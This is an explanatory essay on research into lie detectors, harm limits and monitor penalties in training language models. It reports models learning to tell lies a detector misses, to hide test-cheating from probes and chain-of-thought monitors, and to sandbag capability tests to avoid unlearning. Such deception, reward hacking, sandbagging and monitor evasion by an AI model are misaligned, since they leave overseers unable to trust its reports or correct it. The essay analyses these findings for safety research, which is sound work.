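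The study used 65,000 short conversations written by other language models. Each one gives an AI assistant some facts and a question, followed by a truthful answer and a false one. In one conversation, an app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the false one denies it. In this study, a lie is any answer that contradicts the facts given to the assistant.

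1. Train the detector. Cundy and Gleave ran Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on 5% of the conversations and recorded its internal activity at the end of each answer. From these records, a logistic regression learned to give each answer a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the answer is more likely to be a lie.

2. Choose a decision boundary, the score above which the detector flags an answer. A lower boundary raises the true positive rate, the share of lies that the detector flags, but also the false positive rate, the share of truthful answers that it flags. This detector could catch most lies while flagging only 0.1% of truthful answers. To catch more than 99% of lies, it had to flag over 10% of truthful answers.

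3. Reward the answers in the other conversations. A lie below the boundary goes to the cheap reviewer, who likes it, and earns 2. A truthful answer earns 1. A lie above the boundary goes to the costly reviewer and earns −1. Both reviewers are simulated.

4. Turn the rewards into choices. If the truthful answer has reward R_t and the lie has reward R_l, the reviewers choose the truthful one with probability e^(R_t) / (e^(R_t) + e^(R_l)). They therefore prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie 12% of the time.

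5. Train the model on these choices.

For the last step, Cundy and Gleave compared two methods. Under GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a separate reward model first learns from the choices to predict how much reward any answer would earn. The main model then writes eight new answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average predicted rewards more likely. DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the reward model and trains the main model on the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset. Only GRPO lets the model try out new answers during training and learn from the results.

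The detector affects only the choices in step 4 and has no direct role in the training that follows. (Some coding experiments, which the next section covers, put a deception probe directly into the reward.)

After training, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the models' answers were lies. It agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time. Cundy and Gleave always calculated detector scores by running the original model on the text, so a trained model could lower its score only by writing something different. It could start telling the truth or tell lies that scored lower. These correspond to taxpayers' real and reporting responses, and here the researchers could tell them apart because they knew the facts behind every question.

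### If the detector caught lies at random

Suppose that every lie had the same chance, t, of being caught. Its average reward would be

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t.

Telling the truth always earns a reward of 1, so a lie would no longer earn more on average once the catch rate t reached one third. At a catch rate of 57%, a lie would earn 0.29 on average, and at 70% it would earn −0.10.

The break-even point is slightly higher if the reward model learns only from the reviewers' choices and can't tell which lies the reviewers will catch. It would rate lies above the truth only if the reviewers chose them more than half the time. The share of pairs in which they choose the lie is 0.73 × (1 − t) + 0.12 × t, which falls to half when t is about 38%. By either calculation, a detector that catches 60% of lies should be more than good enough.

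To catch a third of lies with random checks, reviewers would have to check a third of all answers. The experiment had about 120,000 answers, half of them lies. A detector that catches 57% of lies would send about 34,000 answers to the costly reviewers, who would also have to label about 6,000 to train it. If the developer spread those 40,000 checks at random instead, they would catch about a third of the lies, just enough to reach the break-even point.

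Detectors have a much clearer advantage over random checks when lies are rare. In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, a tenth of the answers are lies, and a detector that needs fewer checks catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of truthful answers. Training and using it takes 18,000 checks. The same number of random checks would catch only 15% of lies, so lying would earn about 1.5 on average and would be worthwhile. With the detector, a lie would earn −0.4, as long as the model didn't learn to get past it.

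### How often the models lied

Models trained with GRPO learned to get past weaker detectors. When the detector's true positive rate was below about 70%, more than 85% of their answers were lies, compared with about 22% for the original model. Above that rate, the share of lies dropped steeply. The 70% figure is rough, because Cundy and Gleave place the turning point anywhere from 60% to 75% in different parts of the paper.

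They looked more closely at three trained models, using 100 questions for each.

| Training method | True positive rate of the detector | Average reward for a lie if detection were random | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

The detector missed nearly all of the lies told by the model in the first row, so each lie earned close to 2. If detection had been random, the model would have earned far more by telling the truth.

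With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse. One explanation is that these models learned how often reviewers prefer lies but not which lies get past the detector. A model that lied as often as reviewers chose lies would do so 23% of the time with an 82% detector and 38% of the time with a 57% detector. The DPO model's 15% is fairly close to 23%, while the GRPO model's 93% is far above 38%.

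### Why a fixed detector is easier to get past

The detector's score for a given question and answer is the same every time. A true positive rate of 70% therefore means that the detector always catches the same 70% of the lies in the dataset and always misses the other 30%, not that each lie has a 70% chance of being caught. A model that tells only the kinds of lie the detector misses can lie any number of times without being caught.

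Suppose a model in GRPO training writes eight answers to a question. Five are truthful, two are lies that the detector would catch, and one is a lie that it would miss. If the reward model correctly predicts rewards of 1, −1 and 2 for these three kinds of answer, the average is (5 × 1 − 2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 8 = 0.625. The missed lie is 1.375 above the average and each truthful answer is only 0.375 above it, so training reinforces the missed lie most. Later, the model might write three missed lies and five truthful answers. The average is then 1.375, and training makes the truthful answers less likely because their reward is below it.

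This works only if the reward model can distinguish the lies the detector misses from the ones it catches. The reward model's training data come from 58,500 conversations, each with one lie. A detector that catches 57% of these lies misses about 25,000, which gives the reward model plenty of examples to learn from, while one that catches 95% misses only about 2,900.

Cundy and Gleave tested this explanation with a second type of reward model, trained on the rewards themselves instead of the reviewers' choices. It recognized about 70% of the missed lies when the detector's true positive rate was around 60%, but almost none when the rate was close to 100%. GRPO models trained with this reward model became mostly honest only when the detector's true positive rate reached about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. The turning point therefore depends on both the detector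 and how well the reward model learns.

They doubt that this is the whole explanation. When the detector's rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that the reward model recognized rose only from 35% to 55%, but the share of answers that were lies jumped from about 25% to 90%. A feedback effect like the one in the eight-answer example might explain the jump. Once missed lies are common enough to raise the average reward above 1, training starts to discourage truthful answers.

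A detector can also have a high true positive rate and still miss most lies of a particular kind. A follow-up paper, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), compared lies that models were instructed to tell with lies they told without being instructed to deceive. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers very well, but it flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from a model with 8 billion parameters and 2% of those from a model with 70 billion.

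Uninstructed lies made up only about 9% of the smaller model's lies in the test, so a detector that caught all the instructed ones would still have an overall true positive rate of about 92%. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many of the uninstructed lies were subtle and some gave away almost as much as the truthful answer. Still, a developer who tested the detector mainly on instructed lies would misjudge how well it works on uninstructed ones.

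### Staying close to the original model

GRPO training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, known as KL regularization. The training tries to maximize

R − β × KL,

where R is the predicted reward, KL measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model here was a version of Llama that had first learned to imitate the answers the reviewers chose. It lied fairly rarely, whichever detector Cundy and Gleave had used.

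The strength of the penalty, β, made a large difference when the detector caught about 70% of lies. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed, and at the lowest values the answers also became repetitive. Lying became rare as β increased. The strength of the penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies, and it also made little difference to DPO models trained with such a detector.

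A standard result about this objective helps to explain the pattern. If training worked perfectly, the final model would give each answer with a probability proportional to

p(answer) × e^(R/β),

where p is the reference model's probability of giving it. Suppose the reference model tells the truth 80% of the time, tells lies that the detector catches 15% of the time, and tells lies that it misses 5% of the time. With β at 1, missed lies would rise to about 14% of answers. With β at 0.5 they would rise to about 32%, and with β at 0.1, the normal setting in the experiment, to more than 99%.

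The same formula suggests that even the 95% detector should have failed. With β at 0.1, each missed lie becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to a truthful answer. Even if only one in a thousand of the reference model's answers was a missed lie, the trained model would lie almost all the time. The actual model lied 8% of the time, presumably because its reward model was trained on too few missed lies to learn what they had in common. Cundy and Gleave give a similar explanation for the honest models they trained with 90% detectors.

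The paper acknowledges that its method never removes the incentive to lie. The method works when the model fails to find the lies that would earn a high reward, and a more capable model or reward model might find them with fewer examples.

### Where the scores fell

Taxpayers who respond to an audit trigger often cluster right next to it. The lies of the GRPO model trained with the 57% detector seem to have been spread out instead. Nearly all of them scored below the decision boundary, but many scored much higher than truthful answers do.

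Cundy and Gleave didn't test for bunching, and they report few individual scores. A GRPO model trained with a detector that caught about 68% of lies gave three answers to the same question, which scored roughly 0.000002, 0.0006 and 0.12. The lowest-scoring answer was partly true. The truthful answer in the dataset scored 0.00000002, and the cutoff was above 0.999. Hollinsworth and colleagues also give scores for some lies by trained models, including 0.0009, 0.25, 0.41, 0.64 and 0.90. Those examples come from different models and detectors, so they are only weak evidence that scores are spread out.

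The scores of a model's lies would probably spread out rather than bunch near the cutoff, though this is inferred from how the training works and neither study tested it. A taxpayer gains from each extra euro hidden until the audit risk jumps, but a lie that scores 0.99 earns the same reward as one that scores 0.0001, so stopping just short of the cutoff brings a model no extra reward.

In the formula above, all missed lies have the same R, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Their scores should therefore be distributed as they were among the reference model's missed lies, with a cluster at the boundary only if the reference model already had one there. KL regularization pulls the model back toward the reference model, which could in principle favor lies that are only slightly altered and score just below the boundary, but this effect does not appear in the formula.

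The reward model may also push scores further down. It learns the detector's cutoff from examples, so the reward it predicts probably falls gradually near the cutoff instead of dropping at one exact score. A lie that scores well below the cutoff would then be safer than one just below it. American companies had a similar reason to stay well below the $75 million line, since they couldn't control their market value exactly.

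A developer who looked for a spike of answers just below the boundary could therefore miss a model that lies 93% of the time. Comparing the whole distribution with the scores of known truthful answers would work better. Cundy and Gleave point out that a lower boundary could still catch many of this model's lies, because they scored well above truthful answers, but it would also produce more false alarms.

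Lowering the cutoff works less well for models that lie only occasionally. The DPO model's answers also had raised scores, but 85% of them were true, so a lower cutoff would flag many truthful answers. The GRPO model trained with the 95% detector had scores much like those of truthful answers in the dataset.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Cundy and Gleave trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size. Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They used a method closely related to GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model.

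With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The stricter training boundary might have caught some of these lies, because Hollinsworth and colleagues counted any lie that scored below 0.999 as undetected, whichever boundary they had used in training.

Part of the improvement comes from the starting models. Before this training, the smallest models lied in about 80% of their answers and the largest in less than 20%. The reward models' preference for undetected lies and the reference models' rate of lying both predicted how often the final models told undetected lies, and in most of the experiments the two seemed to matter about equally. The trend is encouraging, but it doesn't show that larger models are worse at finding a detector's weaknesses.

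In the follow-up, lying also changed more gradually with the detector's true positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this is mainly because the KL penalty was adjustable and the reward model was trained for less time. The sharp turning point near 70% may therefore be specific to the original setup.

Estimates of lying also depend on the judge's instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave GPT-4o stricter instructions that counted misleading omissions as lies. For one model trained with a 70% detector, this raised the measured share of lies from 57.5% to 74%. A person reviewed the 33 answers that were judged differently under the two sets of instructions and agreed with the stricter judgment in 28 cases. The original study may therefore have missed some subtler lies.

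The detector worked much less well on unfamiliar data. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared detectors with boundaries set to catch 90% of lies.

| Data used to train the detector | Truthful Llama answers flagged | Truthful Qwen answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of conversations | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other collections of true and false statements | 3.7% to 14% | 43% to 67% |

Detectors trained on other data led to about as few undetected lies as the original detector, so the problem was mainly false alarms. A developer who has to send half of all truthful answers to the costly reviewer saves little by using a detector. A detector trained on text from other models also raised many false alarms on the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers, flagging more than half of the truthful ones at high true positive rates.

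One version of the method skips the reviewer and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, even if it is true. This rule resembles Italy's Sector Studies, in which a low report was itself grounds for an assessment. In the main experiment, skipping the reviewer would save about 48,600 checks with a detector that caught 80% of lies and flagged 1% of truthful answers.

The danger is that false alarms now affect training and could give the model more information about what the detector flags. Cundy and Gleave saw lying increase again when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, though the result was preliminary and came partly from one model that lied much more than the others. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't find this increase, even when the detector flagged about half of truthful answers.

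### Recommendations and held-out detectors

Cundy and Gleave recommend using lie detectors in training only if they catch more than 90% of lies in the kind of data the model will face. They also advise developers to prefer methods that explore less, such as DPO, to keep the model close to a trusted and honest reference model, and to check the result with a detector not used in training.

Some of this advice may be hard to follow. DPO usually produces worse models than methods that let a model learn from its own answers. Developers of reasoning models have been using weaker KL penalties. A developer can measure a detector's true positive rate only on known lies, which may differ from the lies that a model learns to tell.

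The experiment was also simpler than real training. It used one dataset, in which every comparison paired a truthful answer with a lie, and the reviewers followed a fixed formula. Real reviewers also compare better and worse honest answers, which gives a model other ways to earn rewards. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and had already had training that encouraged honesty. Cundy and Gleave expect the same factors to matter elsewhere but think the exact turning point will vary with the data.

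The recommendation to keep a held-out detector, one that has no influence on training, follows from the difference between random and systematic misses. Suppose that 60% of a developer's training runs produce an honest model, and that a held-out detector flags 80% of dishonest models and 5% of honest ones. Of the models that pass, 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.08), or about 88%, are honest. If the developer instead keeps adjusting one model until the detector stops flagging it, the detector is no longer held out. The 88% figure then no longer applies, because the model may have become honest or may have learned what the detector misses.

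A held-out detector also needs different weaknesses from the one used in training. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained new detectors of the same type on the trained models' internal activity, but these missed about the same share of lies as the original detector. So the original had not missed lies simply because the models' internal activity had changed.

GPT-4o was in effect a held-out detector in both studies. It worked because it could compare each answer with the facts in the conversation. A developer may not have such facts when a model reports on work that nobody else has checked.

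## Language models trained under cost limits and monitor penalties

In the lie-detector experiments, the cutoff only decided which reviewer saw an answer. A developer can also build a cutoff into the training objective. One way is to train for the most helpful model whose average harm doesn't exceed a set limit, and theory predicts that such a model will often end up exactly at the limit. Another is to subtract reward whenever a monitor flags the model's work as cheating. This penalty doesn't keep the model near the monitor's cutoff, and training can produce either an honest model or one whose cheating the monitor misses.

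### Why the average ends up at the limit

Suppose each answer earns a reward r for being helpful and has a cost c for the harm it could do. The developer picks a limit d, and the goal is to

maximize E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d,

where E is the average over all of the model's answers. Training algorithms can't easily handle a hard limit, so they usually turn it into a price. The combined formula, called the Lagrangian, is

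L = E[r] − λ × (E[c] − d).

Here the multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of harm, and it can't go below zero. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the model to increase L at the current λ. The second raises λ if average harm is above d and lowers it if average harm is below d. λ settles only when average harm equals d, or when λ has dropped to zero because the model stays under the limit without a penalty.

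If the limit d on average harm rules out a riskier model that earns more reward, the best permitted model has average harm of exactly d. If its average harm were lower, the developer could use the riskier model for a few requests and the permitted model for the rest. Reward would rise and average harm would stay within the limit, so the permitted model couldn't have been the best.

For example, suppose that 80% of requests are harmless, and a full answer to one earns a reward of 10. Another 15% are borderline. A full answer to these earns 8 and has a harm score of 0.2, while a cautious answer earns 2 and does no harm. The last 5% are dangerous. A full answer earns 9 with a harm score of 0.9, and a refusal earns nothing.

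| Rule | Borderline requests answered in full | Dangerous requests answered in full | Average harm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 0.075 | 9.65 |
| Average of at most 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 0.075 | 9.65 |
| Average of at most 0.05 | 100% | 44% | 0.050 | 9.40 |
| At most 0.5 for each answer | 100% | 0% | 0.030 | 9.20 |
| At most 0.05 for each answer | 0% | 0% | 0 | 8.30 |

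An average limit of 0.10 changes nothing. When the limit is 0.05, full answers to the borderline requests account for 0.03, and answers to the dangerous requests account for the other 0.02. The penalty weight settles at 10, where a full answer to a dangerous request is worth 9 − 10 × 0.9 = 0, the same as a refusal.

The same logic applies to limits on how often something happens. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) covers AI agents that have a budget for each task and may exceed it in a set share of runs. Its derivation shows that when the multiplier is positive and below its cap, agents overspend in exactly the allowed share of runs, such as 5% if the developer tolerates 5%.

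### Limits on each answer

In the example, a model that meets an average harm score limit of 0.05 still gives full answers to almost half of the dangerous requests. No single answer has a harm score near 0.05, so a histogram of its answers would show no bunching there. Bunching would appear only in a histogram of different models' average harm scores, if many developers trained models under the same limit.

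A limit on each answer could make answers cluster near the limit. If the model could tone down an answer a little at a time, losing some reward with each step, it would stop as soon as the answer met the limit, much as a taxpayer stops at the last figure that is safe from an audit.

In *Safe RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, with harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Ideally, no answer's harm score would be above zero, but they found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average harm score instead. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also limits the average, because a strict limit would have to hold for every possible answer, which is hard to guarantee.

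After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In the third round, the model was already safe enough that training mostly held harm steady and improved helpfulness, as the theory predicts for a model that has reached its limit. But the limit is loose because it applies to an average of scores that can be negative, so nine answers that score −1 can offset one that scores +9.

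Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, point out that the original method gives no guarantee about how likely a trained model is to meet the limit on average harm. They therefore train the model to a stricter limit, with a margin that depends on how much the harm scores vary, and then test it on prompts they set aside. If the test can't show with high confidence that average harm is within the original limit, the method returns no model.

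Suppose the limit is 0.05, the harm scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the test uses 400 prompts. The standard error of the average is then 0.2 / √400 = 0.01. To pass with 95% confidence, the model has to average about 0.033 or less on the test. A model whose true average is exactly 0.05 would pass only one time in twenty, so it would need a lower true average to pass reliably.

This limit is more reliable, but it still applies to the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions a method that restricts the whole distribution of harm scores, which should make it harder to offset a few very harmful answers with many harmless ones.

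### Measured harm and the limit

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, tested how closely a model follows its limit. The model had 2 billion parameters and answered questions about images. Another AI system scored its answers. Training limited both the average probability that an answer helped with a harmful request and the average probability that the model refused a harmless one. The table shows one training run for each harm limit.

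| Harm limit | Average harm score at the end of training | Multiplier at the end | Harmful answers on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0 | 12.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 12.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.42 | 7.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 3.78 | 6.5% |

The loosest limit stopped constraining the model partway through training, and its multiplier returned to zero. With the limit at 0.10, the average score came close to the limit, and the average over three training runs was 0.10. With the tightest limit, the score was still well above the limit after 80 steps and the multiplier was rising, but a longer run of 120 steps settled. A binding limit therefore predicts where training is heading, though a short run may not get there. The last column isn't directly comparable with the limits, because it comes from different prompts and a different judge.

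The limit also applies to the score, which may be wrong. Han shows that if the scorer is off by b on average, a multiplier that settles between zero and its cap holds the true rate at

d − b.

If the scorer reads 0.03 too low, for instance, a limit of 0.10 produces a true rate of 0.13. One scorer was off by more in the other direction, putting the refusal rate for harmless requests at 0.18 when the true rate was 0.02. To satisfy a limit of 0.10, the model would have needed a true refusal rate of −0.06, which is impossible, so the multiplier on refusals kept rising. This pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harm. Over three runs, 11.9% of answers to test prompts were harmful, compared with 13.1% without any limits. After Han corrected the scores that the limits used, the figure fell to 6.1%.

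The scorer had ranked answers fairly well all along, which is what developers usually test. To show that good ranking isn't enough, Han cubed another scorer's harm scores, which lowers them but keeps their order. The model then appeared to meet its limit almost from the start, the multiplier returned to zero, and harm on the test prompts was 12.2% instead of 7.5%.

Scorers can also react to the wrong features of an answer. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the harm scorer from the 2023 study was sensitive to alarming words. One answer told a novelist that a character couldn't realistically pick a lock without the right tool and should call a locksmith. The scorer gave it 0.80 and classed it as unsafe. A model trained against such a scorer could meet its limit partly by avoiding alarming words.

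Even with accurate scores, the multiplier has no effect if the training algorithm cancels it. Standard GRPO, which the lie-detector experiments used, compares several answers to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their spread. On a harmful prompt, raising the multiplier scales the differences and the spread by the same factor, so the update stays the same. In Han's runs with this version, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm was no lower than without a limit.

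### Fixed prices

A developer could use a fixed penalty for harm instead of adjusting it. In the example with three kinds of request, a penalty of 9 leaves average harm at 0.075, because dangerous requests are still worth answering. At a penalty of 11, the model refuses all of them and average harm drops to 0.03. No fixed penalty reliably produces 0.05, because at exactly 10 the model's net reward is the same whether it answers all of the dangerous requests or none.

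Han found something similar. The run with a limit of 0.10 ended with a multiplier of 1.42 and 7.6% harmful answers. A run with the multiplier fixed at 1.42 from the start produced 12.0% harmful answers, about the same as with no limit. Fixing the multiplier at 2, its peak in the original run, produced 8.1%.

Pandit and colleagues use a fixed price that applies only to harm above the limit:

E[r] − λ × max(E[c] − d, 0).

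In the example, any penalty rate above 10 now leads to average harm of exactly 0.05. Below the limit, harm carries no penalty, so the model answers more dangerous requests. Above it, the penalty for each unit of harm exceeds the reward. This is a kink, as in the tax studies, and the model bunches at it. Pandit and colleagues prove that a high enough penalty rate keeps average harm within any chosen distance of the limit. They also decided against a limit on each answer because they expected it to make training focus on the worst violations and so become brittle.

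### Penalties from a monitor

Developers often can't set a limit on cheating because they can't reliably measure how much a model cheats. They may have a monitor that catches some of it, and they can subtract reward when it does. This creates a notch for each piece of work, where the reward drops by the full penalty just above the monitor's cutoff.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim, Cundy, Gleave and colleagues, 2026) studied such penalties in a coding task. Models earned reward when their programs passed a set of tests. Without being told to cheat, they learned to write programs that contained the expected answers to those tests. The monitor was a probe that, like the lie detector, checked the model's internal activity for signs of deception.

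They distinguish an honest outcome from two kinds of hidden cheating. With an obfuscated policy, the model still cheats but writes text that doesn't set off the probe. With obfuscated activations, the text is still deceptive, but the model's internal activity has changed so that the probe no longer detects the deception.

A strong penalty led to honest models only when training also used KL regularization, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The formula from the previous section, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(R/β), helps explain why.

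Suppose at first 90% of a model's programs are honest, 9% cheat in ways the monitor flags, and 1% cheat in ways it misses. An honest program passes some of the tests and earns 0.3. A cheating program passes all of them and earns 1, minus the penalty if the monitor flags it.

| Monitor penalty | KL strength (β) | Honest | Flagged cheating | Missed cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 76% | 21% | 3% |
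| 1 | 0.5 | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 4% | 53% | 43% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 8% | 0% | 92% |

The monitor penalty removes the flagged cheating, and the KL penalty keeps the missed cheating rare. In the bottom row, the monitor flags almost nothing, so a developer who looked only at the flags would think the training had worked.

A larger penalty can't fix the bottom row, because the penalty doesn't apply to missed cheating. A graded penalty, which rises with the monitor's score, might. Suppose the monitor gives honest programs a score of 0.1 and missed cheating a score of 0.4, below its cutoff of 0.5. If the penalty is three times the score, honest programs earn 0 and missed cheating earns −0.2, so honest programs earn more. But a graded penalty also rewards the model for lowering its score further. A cheating program that scored 0.1 would earn 0.7. With a cutoff, as with the lie detector, lowering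 the score brings no extra reward once it is below the cutoff.

### Detectors that wear out

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the penalty encouraged only the obfuscated policies, while internal activity changed with or without it. In the kind of reinforcement learning they used, the penalty is a number attached to the text the model wrote. Training makes text with a good score more likely, but it doesn't trace the penalty back through the probe to find which internal activity would have lowered it.

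A model's internal activity changes during training even without a monitor penalty, because the model is learning a new task. A probe that learned to recognize deception in the original model can therefore become less accurate, so a falling detection rate isn't enough to show that the model has adapted to its monitor. A developer would need to compare that rate with the rate from a run that had no penalty. Cundy and Gleave avoided this problem by always running their detector on the original model.

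### Penalizing written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI explains in its December 2025 post *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that checking this reasoning can reveal far more misbehavior than checking actions and answers alone. Training usually rewards only the final result, so a model that plans to cheat doesn't reduce its reward by writing down the plan.

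In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested what happens when a model is penalized for planning to cheat. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and used the weaker GPT-4o as the monitor. For two common ways of cheating, a monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of cases, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%.

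They then subtracted reward when the monitor flagged the reasoning. A little of this training reduced the model's cheating and improved its work. After more training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intentions. By the end, the monitor caught almost none of the cheating, though it had been very effective before.

This resembles a reporting response in the tax studies. Training penalized what the model wrote about its plan, which the model could change while still earning the reward for passing the tests. Penalizing the cheating itself would be safer, but developers read the reasoning because they can't always recognize cheating without it.

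### What developers said in 2026

OpenAI has a policy against grading a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. In 2026 it reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally broken this policy. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning revealed less as a result, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

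In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence about a grader that was accidentally shown the model's reasoning. The grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on its scores. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI but pointed out that the tests could have missed a rare effect. Suppose the model mentioned a worrying goal in one of every thousand affected attempts and the grader marked it down each time. That would be only 15 attempts per million, but with this much reinforcement learning, they might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing the general measures of its reasoning.

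Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the reasoning to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller one also affected Opus 4.6. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's safety case for these models didn't rely much on their reasoning.

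The article suggests that checking 100 random examples of what the graders saw would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random checks miss all of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than one in 10,000 samples, so the same audit would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it.

Not every developer tries to avoid this kind of training. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a survey of technical reports on models that anyone can download, describes one developer that trains its model's reasoning heavily against a reward model. The model learned to exploit the reward model's length bias, and the developer had to repeatedly detect and correct this during training.

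Reasoning may also become less informative despite a policy against grading it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about its misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol's does. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning. Most of the decline comes from shorter reasoning that leaves out what a monitor would need, and the gap narrows when Astra reasons at greater length. Training on final answers can also affect how a model reasons, and Redwood Research thinks these indirect effects very plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

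OpenAI says it is looking into monitors that read a model's internal activity, and into training that encourages informative reasoning without giving the model a reason to hide anything. It also says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain point unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations.

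## Language models told that a high test score has consequences

A language model can respond to a cutoff without first being trained with a detector or penalty. In the tests described here, the model reads in a document that scoring above a stated level, usually 50%, will have an unwelcome result, such as losing a skill or not being released. Its only information about the cutoff is this announcement, much as a Spanish firm has only the published €6 million threshold.

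Several models have responded by getting answers wrong on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. There is little evidence on what scores they got, though at least one model seems to have aimed for exactly 50%. The latest OpenAI models don't seem to react to being told about consequences. Researchers disagree about whether the earlier models were avoiding the consequence or doing what they thought the user wanted.

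Developers use tests of dangerous skills to decide which safeguards a model needs. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model that hides such skills could reach the public with too few safeguards.

### The multiplication test

Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported this behavior in December 2024 in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*. Before answering multiplication questions, a model read in its documentation that a score above 50% would lead to unlearning, a kind of training that removes a skill. In the control condition, low scores would lead to unlearning instead. A model that ignored the rule would do equally well in both conditions.

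Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus did worse when high scores would lead to unlearning, even when Apollo had given them no goal to pursue. The aim stated in Sonnet's written reasoning was to avoid the unlearning so that it could be as helpful as possible once deployed.

In a follow-up post, *Ablations for “Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming”*, Apollo reports that Sonnet also underperformed in physics, biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Apollo then changed the consequence of a high score.

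| Result of a high score | Did Sonnet underperform? |
|---|---|
| Unlearning | Yes |
| Unlearning known to make the model more helpful to users | Yes |
| Deployment of a more helpful model | Yes |
| The developers would be very sad | No |

If Sonnet had been trying to please the developers, it should have underperformed when a high score would make them sad. If it had aimed only to get users the most help, it should have accepted the more helpful outcomes. Apollo concludes that Sonnet's implicit goal was closer to being deployed with its capabilities intact. But the last row doesn't rule out every kind of obedience, because a model might treat a formal rule about deployment, but not a remark about the developers' feelings, as part of its instructions.

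### What it takes to land just below the limit

Clustering at a cutoff requires four conditions. The documentation supplies two of them, a jump in the penalty and the score at which it occurs. The model must also gain from a higher score and be able to control its score precisely. If its only incentive is to keep its skills, a score of 0% is as good as 50%. It has a reason to stop at the limit only if it still gains something from correct answers, or if a very low score would look suspicious.

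Models can control their scores to some extent. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) got both large and small models to aim for particular scores, by instructing them or giving them extra training. The researchers picked the scores, so the result doesn't show that models would choose to do this themselves.

A model has a harder time controlling its score when it isn't sure of the answers. Suppose a test has ten questions and the model gets 80% of them right when it tries. To be safe, it answers five wrong on purpose and tries on the rest. It then scores 50% in 33% of runs (0.8⁵ = 0.33), 40% in 41%, and 30% or less in the other 26%. If it tried on six questions, its average score would rise from 40% to 48%, but it would have a 26% chance of going over the 50% limit. A cautious model's scores would spread out below 50%, much as the market values of American companies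 spread out below $75 million.

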